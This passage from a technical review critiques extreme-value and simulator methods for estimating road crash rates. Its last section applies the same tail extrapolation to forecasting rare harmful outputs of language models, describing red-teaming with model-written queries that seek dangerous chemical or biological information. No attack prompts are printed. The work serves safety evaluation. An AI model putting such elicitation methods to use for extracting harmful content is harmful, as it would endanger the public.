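where B is the distribution of ordinary conflicts, such as a lognormal, and H is the generalized Pareto distribution. Because the estimation is Bayesian, it produces a range of plausible thresholds, and the crash estimate can reflect that range. The threshold can also change from one signal cycle to the next as traffic changes. In the Surrey data, crash estimates made this way were more accurate than estimates based on plots or on quantile regression, which sets the threshold as a chosen percentile that varies with conditions.

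This removes a subjective step, but the analyst now has to choose B, and the many ordinary conflicts help determine where the extreme ones begin. If B fits the ordinary conflicts poorly, the estimate of u may shift to compensate. The extrapolation from u to contact still depends on the same few observations and the same shape parameter.

### Estimates against crash counts

Songchitruksa and Tarko's study of Indiana intersections is the best-known comparison with crash records. Jonasson and colleagues reproduce Tarko's chart of twelve intersections around Lafayette, which compares estimates from eight hours of observation with four-year counts of daytime right-angle crashes. The chart stops at 50 crashes, so it leaves out the estimate for site 97903, which is 387, or about one crash every four days over the four years.

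A fitted curve can produce such an error without being far off. Four years of Indiana daylight contain about 70,600 quarter-hours, so 387 crashes correspond to a probability of 0.55% per quarter-hour. Eight hours of video contain only 32 quarter-hours. In that time, a site with a true probability of 0.55% would have an 84% chance of no crash, and a site with a hundredth of that probability would almost certainly have none, so only the shape of the fitted tail can distinguish the two sites.

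Jonasson and colleagues had asked whether near-crashes resemble real crashes, and next to this chart they answer "yes" followed by two question marks. They had seen a much clearer failure in the 100-car study, where the 95% interval for the expected number of crashes was 0.07 to 0.09, but the cars had 14 crashes.

*Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* covered more sites but observed each for less time. The 4,189 lane changes came from 29 freeway segments, each filmed for about three hours, so an annual estimate scales up the observed period by a factor of nearly 3,000. The crash estimates varied so much that the paper recommends comparing return levels instead.

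A return level is the value that an observation should exceed once in a given period, such as the shortest TTC to expect in 100 hours. Because it can lie close to the observed data, it depends much less on the shape than the crash rate does. In the earlier example with 40 near misses in 400 hours, shapes from 0 to −0.3 gave estimates from 21 crashes a year to none. With the same curves, the shortest TTC to expect in 100 hours ranged from 0.58 to 0.83 seconds. This range is precise enough to compare two road designs, but it doesn't determine the crash rate.

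### Road departures on US-23

*Extreme Value Analysis*, a chapter of a University of Michigan study, reports a comparison that looks more successful. Its measure was the time until a car would cross the edge of the road. On a 2.3-mile stretch of US-23, a freeway near Ann Arbor, 43 drivers in instrumented cars made 117 trips without leaving the road. A generalized extreme value distribution, fitted to the smallest edge-crossing time of each trip, predicted one departure in about two million trips. With 65,755 vehicles a day, that is 12 departures a year.

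Records show nine road-departure crashes there in five years, or 1.8 a year. *Extreme Value Analysis* concludes that about 15% of departures end in a crash and calls the estimates "very reasonable", but warns that the data are sparse. The road has 12-foot shoulders, so many drivers who cross the edge can steer back without crashing.

Nobody counted the departures, so the 15% figure is the recorded crash rate divided by the estimated departure rate. Predicting 4 departures a year would have given 45% and predicting 100 would have given 2%, and either share could pass as reasonable. The comparison could have revealed that an estimate below 1.8 a year was too low, since a departure crash requires a departure, but it could hardly have revealed one that was too high. A real test would need a count of departures, for example from tire marks or cameras along the shoulder.

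The 117 trips are also not independent, because the same 43 drivers made them and a driver who stays well inside the lane probably does so on every trip. The extrapolation to two million trips therefore rests on even less information than 117 independent trips would provide.

### How little a few crashes can test

Studies often compare an estimate with a 95% Poisson interval around the recorded count. The Poisson distribution models the number of independent rare events in a fixed time. If a site averages λ crashes in that time, the probability of exactly k crashes is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!.

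Take an intersection with three crashes in three years. The lower limit of the interval is the average at which three or more crashes would have only a 2.5% chance:

1 − e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, which gives λ = 0.62.

The upper limit is the average at which three or fewer would have a 2.5% chance:

e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025, which gives λ = 8.77.

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 crashes a year. Two methods could estimate 0.25 and 2.5, a tenfold difference, and both estimates would fall within the interval.

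An analyst could pass this test without watching any video by estimating five crashes in four years for every intersection. That estimate lies within the 95% interval of every site with one to ten recorded crashes. An estimate from near misses deserves credit only if it does better than this constant guess, for instance by distinguishing sites with two crashes from sites with eight.

Even so, some published estimates fall outside the intervals. The Indiana intersection with seven recorded crashes has an interval of 2.8 to 14.4, which excludes the estimate of zero. The estimate of 387 is far above anything in the chart. In Minsk, five crashes in 11 years give an interval from one crash every 340 days to one every 2,500, and even the best estimate, one every 245 days, is just outside it. All the recorded crashes there involved only property damage, which drivers often don't report. If the records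 contain half of the real crashes, the interval moves to between 170 and 1,240 days and includes the estimate.

Pooling sites tests the average more strongly. Twelve sites with 60 crashes in total have an interval of 46 to 77, so a method that estimates twice as many crashes overall would fail. But a single estimate of 387 would put the total far outside that interval, and excluding it after seeing the result makes the method look better than it is.

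A close match can also result from calibration. Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation*, analyzed four hours of video from a crosswalk in Athens. They fitted four models to the same TTC data:

| Model | Estimated risk | Crashes per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized extreme value | 0.069 | 1.903 | 0.519–4.873 |
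| Generalized Pareto | 0.021 | 0.572 | 0.156–1.466 |
| Bayesian generalized Pareto | 0.021 | 0.571 | 0.156–1.463 |
| GAMLSS, a flexible regression model | 0.006 | 0.169 | 0.046–0.433 |
| Crash record | – | 0.571 | 0.156–1.463 |

The Bayesian model's estimate and interval both match the crash record to three decimals. Kalantari and colleagues call their figures "anchor-calibrated", and the crash record appears to have been the anchor. The interval 0.156–1.463 is exactly the Poisson interval for four crashes in seven years, and dividing the annual crashes by the estimated risk gives about the same number, 27 or 28, for all four models. If so, the match follows from the choice of conversion factor.

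The uncalibrated risks support this reading. Kalantari and colleagues define risk for the threshold models as a probability per interaction, so a risk of 0.021 over the 2,348 interactions they kept would mean about 49 crashes in four hours. The table does show the effect of the model, because the highest estimate is 11 times the lowest and calibration leaves that ratio unchanged.

### Evidence for automated driving

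Developers of automated cars would gain most from a method that works without any crashes. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) estimated the rate of rear-end collisions from a 250,000 km field test and found it reasonable compared with a rate from crash statistics. If a test of that length contains no collisions, the rule of three can only put the rate below one per 83,000 km. That limit is about ten times the human rate for police-reported crashes of every kind, so counting collisions alone would have revealed little.

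One weakness of this comparison is that the benchmark describes average drivers, while trained test drivers drove the cars. Åsljung reports two possible ways to fit the tail. The fit that used only a few of the most extreme events made the drivers appear significantly safer than average, which Åsljung attributes to their training. This explanation is plausible, but an estimate near the average would also have counted as a success. Without a separate measurement of how safe these drivers were, the field test cannot show which fit is right.

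*TRUST-ME* (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018), the final report of the research project, calls the method promising and says that the driving-software company Zenuity was already applying the results in product development. It also notes that the project covered only rear-end collisions and cars with human drivers, and that nobody had yet examined how sensor errors affect the estimates. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) applied BTN to field data from Volvo cars. They chose the threshold by optimizing several criteria at once and reported a mean time between failures with a confidence interval. Such an interval covers random error under the chosen measure and model, but the Minsk and Athens results suggest that those choices can affect the estimate more than random error does.

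Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, assessed the known methods for reducing road testing of assisted and automated driving. For each method, they asked whether the reduction can be quantified, what threatens the method's validity, which steps of the argument are missing, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. They found that several methods have potential, but that all have missing steps or other substantial shortcomings and none can fully replace field tests.

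Extreme value theory needs only the recorded movements of the car and its surroundings. If the fitted tail is correct, analysts can also calculate how much less driving data they need than if they counted crashes. The method's weakness is that the near misses it uses may not represent every kind of crash. Rear-end collisions have a natural measure of closeness, but a car can also hit a pedestrian its sensors never detected, and its own logs would contain no near misses of that kind.

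An estimate that is too uncertain to justify a release may still be useful after release. Åsljung proposes monitoring a fleet in service and stopping it when the extrapolated collision rate exceeds the target. In a simulation study, this stopped unsafe software much sooner than waiting for collisions did, which reduced the risk to the public. A false alarm would take the developer's fleet out of service for a while, which is less serious than the deaths that could result from a falsely reassuring estimate before release.

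The measure still affects how often such a monitor stops a safe fleet. BTN assumes that both vehicles keep their current acceleration, which made it very conservative when another car cut in. Åsljung therefore also computed BTN afterwards from the vehicles' actual motion. In the simulated cut-ins, this version gave only a quarter as many failures.

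## Crash rates from learned simulators: counted, calibrated or extrapolated

An analyst can extrapolate from recorded near misses only where people have already driven. A redesigned intersection or an unreleased driving system has no recordings, so the analyst has to simulate it first. The analyst can then get a crash rate from a learned traffic simulator by counting the simulated crashes, adjusting the simulator until its crash rate matches a known one, or ignoring its crashes and extrapolating from its near misses.

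Counting simulated crashes works only if simulated drivers crash as often as real ones and for the same reasons. Extrapolation needs realistic near misses, which are far more common in training data than crashes, but it also assumes that the trend fitted to near misses holds for crashes. Calibration takes the overall crash rate from crash records and relies on the simulator to distribute it correctly across situations.

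### Five intersections in Leeds

Liu and colleagues compared counting and extrapolation on the same simulated traffic at five intersections in Leeds, all with four arms and traffic lights. From 2021 to 2023, police recorded 17 crashes between vehicles within 20 meters of these intersections, with the fewest at intersection e (one) and the most at intersection d (eight).

The rule-based traffic followed the Wiedemann model in SUMO with its default settings. The learned traffic came from Control-ITRA, a generative network that Inverted AI offers with its own simulator. It was trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. The team tuned neither model to how people drive at these intersections, because such tuning is impossible for a road that hasn't been built. They matched only the number of vehicles, using city sensor counts from between 8 and 9 on weekday mornings.

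They simulated that hour five times per intersection with each model. Control-ITRA works best in runs of up to 20 seconds, so they ran each hour as 360 segments of ten seconds. One simulated hour took about ten hours to compute.

To extrapolate, they fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the smallest times-to-collision (TTCs), as described earlier. They fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the five crash rates. They also pooled the near misses from all five hours and fitted them once. The table gives crashes per year.

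| Intersection | Police record (95% interval) | Counted, learned traffic | Extrapolated, hours averaged | Extrapolated, hours pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 (0.21–2.92) | 0 | about 1 | 0.7 or 1.3 |
| b | 1 (0.21–2.92) | 0 | 1.79 | 0.01 |
| c | 0.67 (0.08–2.41) | 1,752 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| d | 2.67 (1.15–5.25) | 47,304 | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| e | 0.33 (0.01–1.86) | 0 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The extrapolated rates for intersection a are calculated from the study's average errors, which allow two values for the pooled rate. All five averaged estimates and three of the five pooled estimates fall inside the intervals, but none of the counts do.

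The Wiedemann traffic gave an estimate of zero at every intersection, including the four where the fit was invalid. The team repeated the analysis with the Intelligent Driver Model and again got only zero or invalid estimates, and neither rule-based model produced any simulated crashes.

Liu and colleagues conclude that learned models can already reproduce conflicts realistically, but not crashes. They suggest this is because the training data contain many conflicts but hardly any crashes. As evidence that the conflicts are realistic, they report that the learned model's times to collision were closer to field data than the Wiedemann model's, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.025 against 0.106. However, the field data came from other intersections, and this divergence depends very little on the few smallest values, which determine the extrapolation. The learned model's cars also almost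 never exceeded 10 m/s, possibly because faster driving was scarce in the training data.

### What five simulated hours can reveal

At the recorded rates, the five intersections together would have about 0.003 crashes in 25 simulated hours. Even a perfect simulator would almost certainly have produced none, so very little can be inferred from the three counts of zero. By the rule of three, five hours without a crash only imply a rate below about 5,300 crashes a year.

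One crash in five hours is equivalent to 1,752 a year, with a 95% interval from about 44 to 9,800. Even the lower end is far above the real rate at intersection c, but the size of the excess is almost unknown. Intersection d is more informative because it had 27 simulated crashes, which correspond to between 31,000 and 69,000 a year. Its simulated rate is roughly 18,000 times the recorded one. Police records leave out minor bumps that a simulator counts, but unreported crashes could hardly explain more than a small part of that difference.

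Of the 28 simulated crashes, 27 happened at intersection d. Something particular to that intersection, such as a layout unlike those in the training data or an error in the digital map, seems a more likely cause than a shortage of crashes in the training data, since the same network drove at all five intersections. If a single fault caused most of the crashes, they are not independent, and the interval above is too narrow. An engineer could check this by looking at where in the intersection the 27 crashes happened.

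In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) make what looks like the opposite complaint, that even detailed simulators produce too few of the situations that lead to severe crashes. They point out that simulators usually randomize conditions independently, so a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility usually coincide less often than they should. Both complaints can be true of the same simulator, because it can produce thousands of collisions through its own errors and still lack those that result from unlucky combinations of conditions.

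Running the simulator longer would not be a practical way to increase the small crash counts. If the learned traffic at intersection d crashed exactly as often as real traffic, ten crashes would take nearly four years of simulated time. At ten computing hours per simulated hour, that is about 37 years on one machine. Importance sampling or multilevel splitting could shorten the runs but would not correct any error in the simulator's crash rate.

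### Checking the extrapolated rates

The extrapolated rates look much better than the counts, but a constant guess of 1.5 crashes a year would also fall inside all five intervals. Guessing one crash a year everywhere, a value chosen with hindsight, gives an average error of 0.53, compared with 0.61 for the averaged estimates and 0.56 for the pooled ones.

The comparison with the rule-based model is also less close than the published errors suggest. That model's average error of 0.67 comes from intersection c alone, because Liu and colleagues excluded the four invalid fits. Counting all five estimates as zero would give an average error of 1.13.

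The averaged estimates rank the intersections in the correct order, with d first, except that the last two, e and c, are swapped. A random ordering would do at least as well about one time in 30.

The formula raises a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues print the annual crash frequency as

N = R × T/t,

where R is the probability that one exceedance is a crash, t is the simulated time and T is a year. As noted earlier, the right-hand side should also contain n_u, the number of exceedances. The omission could be a misprint, but the pooled parameters make it possible to check. At intersection d, the threshold is a TTC of 0.8 seconds, the scale is 0.21 and the shape is −0.15, so

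R = (1 − 0.15 × 0.8/0.21)^(1/0.15) ≈ 0.0035.

Multiplying by 8,760/5 gives 6.2 crashes a year for intersection d, but the published estimate is 2.11. Rounding in the printed parameters could lower the calculated figure to no less than about 4.4, and including n_u, the number of exceedances, could only raise it. The published rate therefore cannot include n_u. For intersections a, b, c and e, the formula without n_u gives 0.5, 0.002, 0 and 0.02. Given the rounding, these agree with the published values if the published value for a is 0.7. It is unclear why the published estimate for d is even lower than the formula without n_u gives.

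The missing factor could be large. If each intersection had 100 exceedances in five hours, the corrected pooled estimates would be 100 times the published ones: at least 70 crashes a year at intersection a, one at b, none at c, 211 at d and four at e. Only the estimate for b would then lie inside its interval. The actual counts surely differ, so the intersections' ranking by crash rate could also change.

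Without n_u, the estimate also depends on how long the simulation runs. Doubling t halves N, although the traffic is no safer. In the correct formula, the number of exceedances also roughly doubles, so the two effects cancel. Omitting n_u is probably one reason the pooled estimates are lower than the averaged ones, since pooling divides by five hours instead of one. It cannot be the only reason, because the two estimates for intersection b differ by a factor of about 180 rather than five. An average of five separate estimates can also depend almost entirely on the one hour with the heaviest fitted tail.

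Another error works in the opposite direction. The simulations represent the morning peak, but the formula scales their results to all 8,760 hours of the year, as if traffic were always that heavy. The agreement with police records could therefore result from two errors that partly cancel.

The Leeds study provides evidence that a learned model can produce the smooth tail of small TTCs that an extrapolation needs, even at a site it was not tuned to. The default rule-based traffic did not produce a smooth tail. Rule-based models may still be useful for this purpose, since Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that successfully predicted crashes with the Wiedemann model after calibrating it to trajectories from the same intersections. It is still unknown whether the learned model's near misses give the right crash rate. Recomputing the estimates with the exceedance counts and a realistic daily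 traffic profile would be a good start.

### NeuralNDE: a simulator with an adjustable crash rate

A developer can remove most of the unrealistic crashes, instead of disregarding them, and keep just enough to match the real crash record. *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with a simulator called NeuralNDE, applied to a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors track every vehicle.

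NeuralNDE has three main parts. The behavior network is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and treats each vehicle somewhat as a language model treats a word. It uses the last two seconds of all the vehicles' motion to predict a Gaussian distribution for each vehicle's next positions, and the simulator samples from these distributions every 0.4 seconds. During training, a second network classified trajectories as simulated or recorded, which made the simulated cars less likely to drift off the road.

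On its own, the behavior network produces far too many crashes, so a conflict critic checks each sampled step for overlapping vehicles. If it finds a crash of type j, such as a rear-end collision, the simulator lets it happen with an acceptance probability p(j). If the simulator rejects the crash, the step goes to the third part, the safety mapping network, which moves the vehicles apart along their directions of travel. Yan and colleagues trained this network on randomly generated positions to imitate a simple rule under which vehicles about to collide repel each other.

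The acceptance probabilities come from crash data in two stages. First, every crash type gets the same probability p. The developer runs the simulator, compares its crash rate with the real one, and updates p until they agree:

p_new = p_old × (real crash rate) / (simulated crash rate).

Then the developer adjusts each type separately:

p(j) = p × (real share of type j) / (simulated share of type j).

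Suppose accepting 1% of crashes gives a rate four times too high. The next trial accepts 0.25%. If rear-end collisions then make up 60% of simulated crashes but 30% of real ones, their acceptance probability falls to 0.125%, and the probability for under-represented types rises. The weighted average stays at 0.25%, so the total crash rate does not change.

This procedure can only select among crashes that the behavior network generates. If the network never generates a type of crash, that type's simulated share is zero and the second formula has no solution. The same limit applies within a type. If the network generates only rear-end collisions caused by small errors in position, rear-end collisions caused by a long glance at a phone will be missing.

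### What NeuralNDE matched by design

NeuralNDE produced 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometer over about 15,000 simulated hours, compared with 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ in reality. The real rate is about 100 times the national rate for police-reported crashes, partly because it counts only distance driven inside one of the most crash-prone roundabouts in Michigan.

Yan's 2023 dissertation, *Simulating Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that the real crash rate comes from 14 crashes in 116,000 kilometers over about 75 days. The 95% interval for 14 crashes is 7.7 to 23.5, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.66 to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ per kilometer. The simulator's rate is within 4% of the recorded rate, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in the true rate. The developers adjusted p until the rates agreed, so the match confirms that the adjustment worked but does not test the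 behavior model.

The other comparisons differ in how much they reveal. The last column gives Hellinger distances, which are zero for identical distributions.

| Statistic | Real data | Used to set the acceptance probabilities? | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash type | 520 police-reported crashes, 2016–2020 | Yes | 0.019 |
| Crash severity | The same 520 crashes | No | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| Distances below 10 m | Trajectories from the roundabout | No | 0.05 to 0.08 |
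| Post-encroachment time (PET) | Trajectories from the roundabout | No | 0.05 to 0.08 |

Severity is a real test, because the developers computed it from the change in speed at impact and did not tune it. But the test is easy, because 498 of the 520 real crashes caused no injury and the other 22 caused minor injuries. A simulator whose crashes never injured anyone would have a mismatch of only 0.15.

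Comparing distances and PETs tests whether the simulator produces realistic close encounters, though the behavior network learned from trajectories at the same roundabout. Distances below 10 meters are also common in a busy roundabout, where cars queue and drive side by side. These comparisons provide little evidence of how realistic the simulator is at gaps of a few centimeters or PETs of a tenth of a second.

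The safety mapping network could distort near misses in that range. In Yan's experiments, removing the network raised the crash rate by several orders of magnitude. For every crash that occurs in NeuralNDE, the network probably turns hundreds or more into very narrow escapes, whose margins depend on the repulsion rule instead of human braking. Combining calibration with extrapolation therefore calls for caution, because the calibrated crash rate may be right even when the near misses closest to contact are artificial.

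The same experiment illustrates how poorly ordinary realism scores reflect the tail. Without the safety mapping network, the simulator's speed mismatch was 0.037, slightly better than the full simulator's 0.040, but its crash rate was completely unrealistic.

### A new site and a new kind of driver

A stronger test would keep the acceptance probabilities from Ann Arbor, retrain the behavior network on ordinary traffic from another roundabout, and compare the simulated crash rate with the crash record there. The simulated rate should be roughly right if the probabilities describe how often people generally fail to avoid a crash, but probably not if they only correct the errors of one trained network.

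Yan and colleagues trained NeuralNDE on a second roundabout, near Aachen in Germany, but compared only speeds, distances and yielding there. They also connected a roundabout and an intersection into a small network. The reference traffic for the network came from SUMO, so that experiment tested whether NeuralNDE could imitate another simulator. They did not compare simulated crash rates with real ones in either experiment.

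Eight crashes are enough to estimate a crash rate to within about a factor of two. Collecting that many would take six weeks at the Ann Arbor roundabout's crash rate, but eight years at a Leeds intersection with one crash a year.

A self-driving car is a harder test of a calibrated simulator than a new roundabout is. Calibration makes r, the ratio of simulated to real failure probability, equal to 1 for the average human driver at the calibration site. A car that drives differently has different failures, and r can be far from 1 for those.

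Suppose half of the real crashes at a roundabout entrance happen because the entering driver misjudges a tight gap, and half because the driver does not look. The behavior network produces only misjudged gaps, and the calibration doubles their frequency to reach the right total. A self-driving car that slows down to leave more room prevents every crash of the first kind but none of the second. Its real crash rate at the entrance is half the human rate, while its simulated rate is zero. Nobody can detect this error from the calibration data, because both causes lead to the same type of crash.

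Yan and colleagues also raise the concern that people may behave differently around a self-driving car. Some may cut in more readily if they expect it to yield. A simulator trained only on encounters between human drivers has no data on this. The most direct check would be to simulate a self-driving car that is already in service, predict its rate of each type of crash, and compare the predictions with its crash record.

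### Adding inattention to rule-based drivers

Calibration can also start with simulated drivers who never crash and then add mistakes. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, used this approach to test the open-source driving system Autoware in TeraSim. The surrounding cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model and a standard lane-changing rule. At every time step, each driver has a small probability of starting to ignore something, such as another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign. Each lapse lasts for a certain time.

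The team set these probabilities using five years of crash data from Michigan. The simulated traffic had 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, compared with a real rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶. The types and locations of the crashes also resembled the record for Ann Arbor. As with NeuralNDE, the team had fitted the simulator to these statistics. The simulator also produced a wide range of traffic densities, speeds and waiting times at lights, but the team had no real data to compare them with.

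Human-error models have an advantage over acceptance probabilities when the tested car is new, because they represent a cause of crashes and the simulator computes the consequences. If a self-driving car stops abruptly, a simulated driver who is ignoring it will run into it, even if the calibration data contained no similar crash. The simulated lapses also last for many time steps, as real ones do.

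The accuracy of the result still depends on how correctly crashes are divided among causes. Some drivers crash because they misjudge a speed or take a deliberate risk. If the calibration attributes those crashes to inattention, the simulator will have too many inattentive drivers, and a car that depends on others paying attention will look more dangerous than it is.

The target crash rate also covers all of Michigan, while the simulated road network, a copy of the Mcity test facility, has six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts in a small area. The roundabout used for NeuralNDE had about 65 times as many crashes per mile as the state average. It was unusually dangerous, but the difference shows how strongly the rate per mile depends on the kind of road. A network made up mostly of junctions should arguably have a higher crash rate than the state as a whole, in which case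 the simulated drivers are too careful.

Autoware had 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile in this traffic, about 1,000 times the human rate. No plausible calibration error could account for a gap that large, but the exact ratio depends on how often simulated drivers make mistakes. In several crashes, Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout and did not slow down for a vehicle that was about to enter without yielding. If the model makes such entries twice as common as they are in real traffic, it roughly doubles these crashes. An error of that size could reverse the conclusion for a system only slightly safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

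### Setting the risk level directly

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *RADE*, let the tester choose how dangerous the traffic should be. RADE is a diffusion model that generates the motion of all vehicles together. It learned from recordings of the roundabout near Aachen, without crash records. The developers labeled each 3.2-second clip with a risk level based on its smallest PET, in seconds:

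risk = exp[ −5 · max(0, PET/3.2 − 0.05) ].

A PET of 0.16 seconds or less gives a risk of 1, and a PET of one second gives about 0.27. During simulation, the network receives the desired risk as an additional input and generates traffic to match it.

Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 30 seconds at each risk level. The share with a crash rose from 20.6% at a risk of 0.3 to 50.6% at a risk of 1. When they also increased the traffic volume with the risk, the share rose from 7.3% to 88.9%. Distances between vehicles and yielding behavior stayed close to the recordings at low and high risk, while speeds deviated slightly. Wang and colleagues did not compare the simulated crash rates with real ones.

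RADE was designed for stress tests, so its crash rates are not estimates of the real rate. A tester who wanted one would have to add up

failure rate = Σ P(risk level) × P(crash | risk level),

where the sum runs over all risk levels. Recordings can supply the first factor, but the second needs validation too. At a risk of 0.3, RADE has a crash about every two minutes. The Ann Arbor roundabout had one about every 64 daytime hours. If the German roundabout is similar, traffic could be at that risk level for only about one minute in 1,800, and all the rest would have to be free of crashes. PETs of about a second are probably much more common than that in a busy roundabout, so RADE seems to turn too many close encounters into crashes.

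### Generators that learn from real crashes

Other generators use real crashes to determine how a dangerous situation develops. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network only on risky situations from human driving. It summarizes each situation by seven numbers, such as the relative position and speed of the two vehicles. An ordinary motion model drives the traffic until the simulator detects a risk factor. The simulator then adjusts that model to move the vehicles toward states like those in the crash data.

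This makes efficient use of a small number of crashes, because the ordinary model still supplies most of the motion. However, the resulting crash frequency depends on the switch between the two modes. To get a failure rate, a tester would need to know how often the same transition occurs in real traffic, which cannot be determined from a collection of only risky situations.

CrashSim, introduced in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), makes more detailed use of crash records. It starts from a recorded, ordinary scene. A model that processes images and text uses the scene and statistics on common crash types to pick a vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash. CrashSim then retrieves a similar reconstructed crash from a small library based on SHRP 2, a large American driving study. A diffusion model generates new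 trajectories for the scene, guided by the relative motion and timing of the retrieved crash.

The main comparison concerns the seconds before impact. Peng and colleagues divide each crash into the formation of an intention, awareness of the risk, an emergency response and the collision. In two competing generators, the other vehicle mostly kept accelerating toward the tested car. In CrashSim it usually braked, as in real crashes. The emergency response took up 22% of the crash sequence in CrashSim, compared with 32% in real crashes and 12% when CrashSim ran without retrieved crashes. Retrieval therefore closed half of the gap, but the emergency response is still too small a share of CrashSim's crashes. The real crashes in this comparison appear to come from the same collection as the ones CrashSim retrieves, so the result does not show how well the method works for other crashes.

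Peng and colleagues also compared the mix of generated crash types with the real mix. The total variation distance, the share of generated crashes that would have to change category for the two to match, was 0.093, compared with 0.281 without the model that interprets the scene. This comparison is not independent either, because that model's instructions include the real crash statistics. Lane-change crashes remained too common because the original scenes contain many vehicles in adjacent lanes.

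None of these comparisons concerns how often crashes happen. The probability of a particular kind of crash is

P(crash of type j) = P(crash) × P(type j | crash),

and CrashSim addresses only the second factor. For human drivers, a tester could take the first factor from crash records. A new driving system has no such record, and its own mix of crashes may differ from the human one.

Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and tested five driving programs on it. The gap between the best and worst programs was 0.58 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.08 on ordinary scenes. An engineer can use such differences to find weaknesses, but to convert them into crashes per mile, they would also need to know how often each scene really occurs and have evidence that the other drivers respond to the tested car as people would. Peng and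 colleagues list more reactive traffic as a remaining improvement.

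## Forecasting rare failures of language models from small tests

Developers of language models also have to predict rare failures from small tests. They may try a few thousand queries before release, and users then send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied extreme value extrapolation to this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured how close each test query came to causing a failure, then extended the trend to many more queries than they had tested.

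### The failure probability of a single query

A language model chooses its output partly at random, so the same query can lead to a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. The elicitation probability of a query, p, is the probability that an output shows the unwanted behavior. If p is one in a million, a single attempt will almost certainly look safe, but the query is still a thousand times as likely to produce the behavior as one with a p of one in a billion. Elicitation probability therefore measures how close a query is to causing a failure, much as time-to-collision (TTC) measures how close an encounter on the road is to a crash.

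A query's failure probability is a better measure than time to collision (TTC) in one respect, because a tester can estimate it by sending the language model the same query as often as needed. An analyst can't tell from a TTC of 0.5 seconds how likely a crash was. That depends on how often drivers in that situation fail to react, and nobody can repeat the same near miss with the same two drivers a thousand times. A traffic simulator can restart a scene many times, but the resulting crash probability depends on its simulated drivers. With a single query, only the output of the language model under test varies, and a behavior model matters only for deciding which queries to try.

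Estimating a small p by repeated sampling takes many outputs. By the rule of three, 100 harmless outputs show only that p is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead used the probability of one specified harmful output, or of a keyword in it. They could compute this exactly from the model's word probabilities, without sampling, but it leaves out every other wording that would do the same harm.

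### From ten scores to a forecast

The method has five steps, with natural logarithms throughout:

1. Measure p for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. It is −2.63 for one in a million, −1.53 for 1% and 0.37 for 50%.
3. Rank the scores. The estimated share of all queries that score at least as high as the i-th highest is S = i/(m + 1).
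4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares.
5. To forecast the score that one query in n exceeds, set S = 1/n, which gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert back with p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) inferred the formula in step 3 from a graph in the original paper. The original prints log n − b in step 5, which appears to be a sign error.

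A straight line on this scale corresponds to an exponential tail, so the method in effect sets the shape parameter to zero instead of estimating it. This avoids the large swings in the forecast that an estimated shape can cause, but the forecast will be wrong if the true tail is curved on this scale.

Suppose a developer tests 999 queries and none produces a failure. The highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000, the tenth highest is one in a million, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The fit gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5.

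| One query in | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Tenth highest in the test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Highest in the test |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The worst of 100,000 queries should thus produce a failure about once in 60 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this the worst-query risk. They also forecast the aggregate risk, the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

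1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

In the example, this is about 12% for 100,000 queries. A developer who averaged the 999 measured probabilities would get less than 2%, because most of the risk comes from queries too rare to appear in the test.

The forecast depends heavily on the few highest scores. If the highest probability were one in 30,000 and the other points still lay on a line, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%.

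### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all designed to obtain harmful information. They used a small part of each set as the test and a much larger part as the simulated deployment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both answered the queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the value for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

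They compared the method with a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. Over all test sizes from 100 to 1,000 queries, the results for worst-query risk were:

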